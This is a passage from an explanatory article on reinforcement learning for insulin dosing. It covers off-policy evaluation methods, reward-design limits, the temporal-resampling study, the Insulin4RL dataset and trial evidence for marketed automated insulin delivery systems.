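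Two rewards that both looked acceptable would probably differ much less. In simulation, well-trained agents using Kovatchev's formula and Magni's differed by 0.4 points. A trial would need about 1,900 people per group to detect that difference, or fewer if each person tried both rewards.

### Scoring a policy on old records

Because trials are difficult, researchers usually judge a new policy by off-policy evaluation. They use records of clinicians' treatment decisions to estimate the return the new policy would have earned on the same patients.

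Importance sampling, which the Seldonian experiment also used, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the new policy's. Wang and colleagues used a weighted version:

$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi_1(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $G_i$ is the return recorded for patient $i$, $\pi_1$ is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded dose, and $\pi_0$ is the probability that clinicians would. The ratios $\pi_1/\pi_0$ multiply across doses, so a patient's weight can become extreme. Suppose each of a patient's recorded doses has probability 0.8 under the new policy and 0.5 under the clinicians' policy. RL-DITR divides a day into seven periods, so the patient's weight is about 27 after one day and about 14 million after five. Weights this extreme can make an estimate depend on a few patients, as Gottesman and colleagues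 warned.

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids these weights. It trains a function $Q(s,a)$ to predict the return from giving dose $a$ in state $s$ and following the new policy $\pi$ afterwards. Each recorded step supplies a target:

$$Q(s,a)\approx r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

Each record describes a patient in state $s$ who received dose $a$ and moved to state $s'$, and the reward was $r$. The algorithm adjusts $Q$ until its prediction for $s$ and $a$ matches, as closely as possible across the records, $r$ plus the discounted prediction for following the policy from $s'$. It then averages the predictions over the patients' starting states. If the policy prefers doses that clinicians rarely gave, the predictions for those doses are partly guesswork.

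Both methods need a reward, either in $G_i$ or in $r$. If researchers use the reward that trained the policy, the evaluation has the same faults as that reward. Suppose two policies lead to the same glucose readings except for one a day, which is 225 mg/dL under the first policy and 35 mg/dL under the second. RL-DITR's reward is −1 for both readings, so off-policy evaluation with this reward would rate the two policies as equal, even with unlimited records and no estimation error.

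Researchers can avoid this by scoring the policy a second time with a different reward. If $r$ is 1 for every reading below 54 mg/dL and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the same algorithm estimates how many such readings each patient would have. The estimate would be rough because severe lows are rare in hospital records, but it would measure the harm in question.

### How researchers evaluated the cardiac surgery model

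Desman and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation both to choose their model and to evaluate it. They trained 200 models on the records of 5,228 patients, scored each on another 920 and kept the one with the best lower confidence limit. They then scored it on 649 patients from a separate database covering many hospitals.

| Patients | Model's estimated return | Clinicians' return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
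| 920 used to choose the model | 0.00 | −1.29 | 1.29 |
| 649 from the separate database | −0.63 | −1.02 | 0.39 |

The model's advantage shrank by more than two-thirds on the new patients. Picking the best of 200 models favours those that scored well by chance, but judging by the width of the confidence interval, chance in the sample of patients would explain only about 0.1 points of the drop. The rest could come from differences between hospitals, or from errors in the fitted function that the interval doesn't cover.

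A higher return is also hard to interpret because this reward scores glucose levels of 30 and 220 mg/dL the same. The totals therefore can't show whether the model would prevent low glucose or only high glucose.

Desman and colleagues therefore added a check that doesn't use the reward. Two endocrinologists reviewed 20 patients and wrote down the dose they would have given each hour, after seeing what happened next. Measured against their doses, the model had a lower average error than the treating clinicians, at 0.90 units versus 1.97 for patients from the main database and 1.90 versus 2.24 for the others. Two other senior doctors then rated the dosing plans for safety, effectiveness and acceptability without knowing who had written them, and scored the model's plans at least as highly as the human experts'.

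This is more convincing than the estimated returns, because the experts could object to a dose that would have earned a high reward. But 20 patients is a small sample. Only 7.6 per cent of patients in the main database had any reading below 70 mg/dL, so a group of 20 would typically include one or two such patients. An average error also gives a unit of insulin too much the same weight as a unit too little.

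The model's doses seem cautious where they differ most from clinicians' doses, at glucose levels of about 140 mg/dL. Clinicians in the main database gave an average of 5.9 units of insulin at those levels, and the model recommended 1.8. It generally recommended less insulin than clinicians gave below 180 and more above 200, as one would expect from a reward with a target range of 140 to 180. No patient has received the model's doses, so whether the smaller ones would prevent low blood glucose is untested.

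### What fixed time windows do to the records

Off-policy evaluation can also fail when the reward is sound. In *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) tested the effect of averaging records over fixed time windows, such as the four-hour steps common in sepsis research. They used the UVA/Padova simulator, where they could compare a policy's estimated performance with its actual performance.

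They first recorded a trained agent treating simulated patients at irregular intervals, then made three kinds of dataset from the record. The first kept the original timing, the second added a decision every ten minutes, and the third averaged the data into windows of two or four hours. They then trained the same offline algorithms on each and tested the resulting policies in the simulator.

The two algorithms designed to improve on the recorded treatment clearly did so with the original timing. They performed worse when decisions were added, worse still with two-hour windows, and worst with four-hour windows.

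Averaging can even make an effect appear to come before its cause. Suppose a patient eats at 12:30 and the insulin rate goes up at 12:45. With two-hour windows, both events fall between noon and 2 p.m. The dataset pairs the insulin from that window with observations from the previous window, so that the agent can't see the future. The meal then appears only in the observations for the next dose, so the insulin increase seems to come before the meal.

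For policies trained on averaged data, fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as those of the original treatment, but in the simulator these policies only matched that treatment or did worse. Its estimates were reasonably accurate for the other two kinds of data. It failed on the averaged data because it used the same distorted records as the training, and so reproduced the same errors about insulin's effects.

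This experiment is strong evidence that a favourable estimate can be wrong, because the true result was known. It tested one evaluation method, in simulated patients, on policies that could choose any insulin rate. Desman and colleagues used hourly steps, which are shorter than the experiment's windows and may distort the records less. RL-DITR groups all events within each of its seven daily periods, so its records could be distorted in the same way as the experiment's.

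### A dataset with the original timing

Frost and Harris built Insulin4RL, an intensive care dataset, so that researchers could use real patient records without dividing them into fixed time windows. It treats each glucose measurement as a decision point, because a clinician would be likely to ask for advice then. The recorded action is whether the clinician then kept the infusion rate, changed it or stopped the infusion. The dataset leaves out rate changes of more than 5.5 units an hour, so a model trained on it can't learn from the largest corrections.

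Frost and Harris trained several policies on the data and scored them with fitted Q-evaluation. Every policy trained by reinforcement learning had a higher estimated return than the clinicians. The highest-scoring one accounted for the actual time between decisions. But these estimates are based on the training reward, which penalises a glucose level of 54 mg/dL slightly less than one of 250 mg/dL, so they don't show that any policy would cause fewer lows.

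Anyone with access to the data can check whether the results hold for real patients, because the data include the actual glucose value before and after each decision. A researcher could rescore the trained policies on readings below 54 mg/dL, as described above.

Better timing does not remove the other weaknesses of old records. Frost and Harris point out that clinicians respond to things at the bedside that nobody records, and that fitted Q-evaluation can be inaccurate for treatments unlike those in the data. All the patients come from one American institution. Desman and colleagues trained their model on the same hospital database, so Insulin4RL would not be an independent test of it.

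### What pumps on sale use now

Marketed pumps use explicit rules to protect against low blood glucose. According to *Digital Health in Diabetes Care*, early systems stopped insulin when the sensor reading fell below a threshold (low-glucose suspension), later ones stopped it when they predicted a low, and current hybrid systems can also add correction doses when glucose rises sharply.

Reinforcement learning is not part of routine care. *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes*, a review from June 2026, calls it an emerging research tool. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, published a month later, covers systems that need no meal announcements. One of the reinforcement learning controllers it describes was tested on virtual patients.

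The evidence for marketed systems is much stronger. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of 65 randomised trials with 3,623 participants, in which automated insulin delivery raised time in range by about 12 percentage points. Individual trials have also measured lows directly:

- In *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, 142 people who already had fairly good average glucose used either an automated pump or injections for six months. Time below 70 mg/dL was 4.8 percentage points lower with the pump, or about 69 minutes a day.
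- *Continuous glucose monitoring, automated insulin delivery, and remote care in adolescents* describes a six-month trial of the Control-IQ system in 168 people. Time in range rose from 61 to 71 per cent without more hypoglycaemia.

Automated insulin delivery systems are now spreading beyond type 1 diabetes. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports a trial in 319 people in which time in range rose from 48 to 64 per cent with an automated pump. In the AIDING trial, hospital patients spent 67.7 per cent of the time in range with automated delivery and 40.8 per cent with injections, according to ADA Meeting News (2026). A learned controller would have to improve on these products, not on the simple controllers that many simulation studies use for comparison.

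Regulators already give simulation a formal role. The US Food and Drug Administration had to approve the Virginia trial, and UVA says a computer simulation by one of the researchers helped win that approval. The request was to treat 16 closely watched adults, a much smaller step than selling a product.

*Continuous glucose monitoring, automated insulin delivery, and remote care in adolescents* notes that the minimum age and availability of products already on sale vary by country, pump model and software version. Retraining an agent on a new reward would change its dosing software, so a manufacturer would probably have to submit it for regulatory review again even if the pump and sensor stayed the same.
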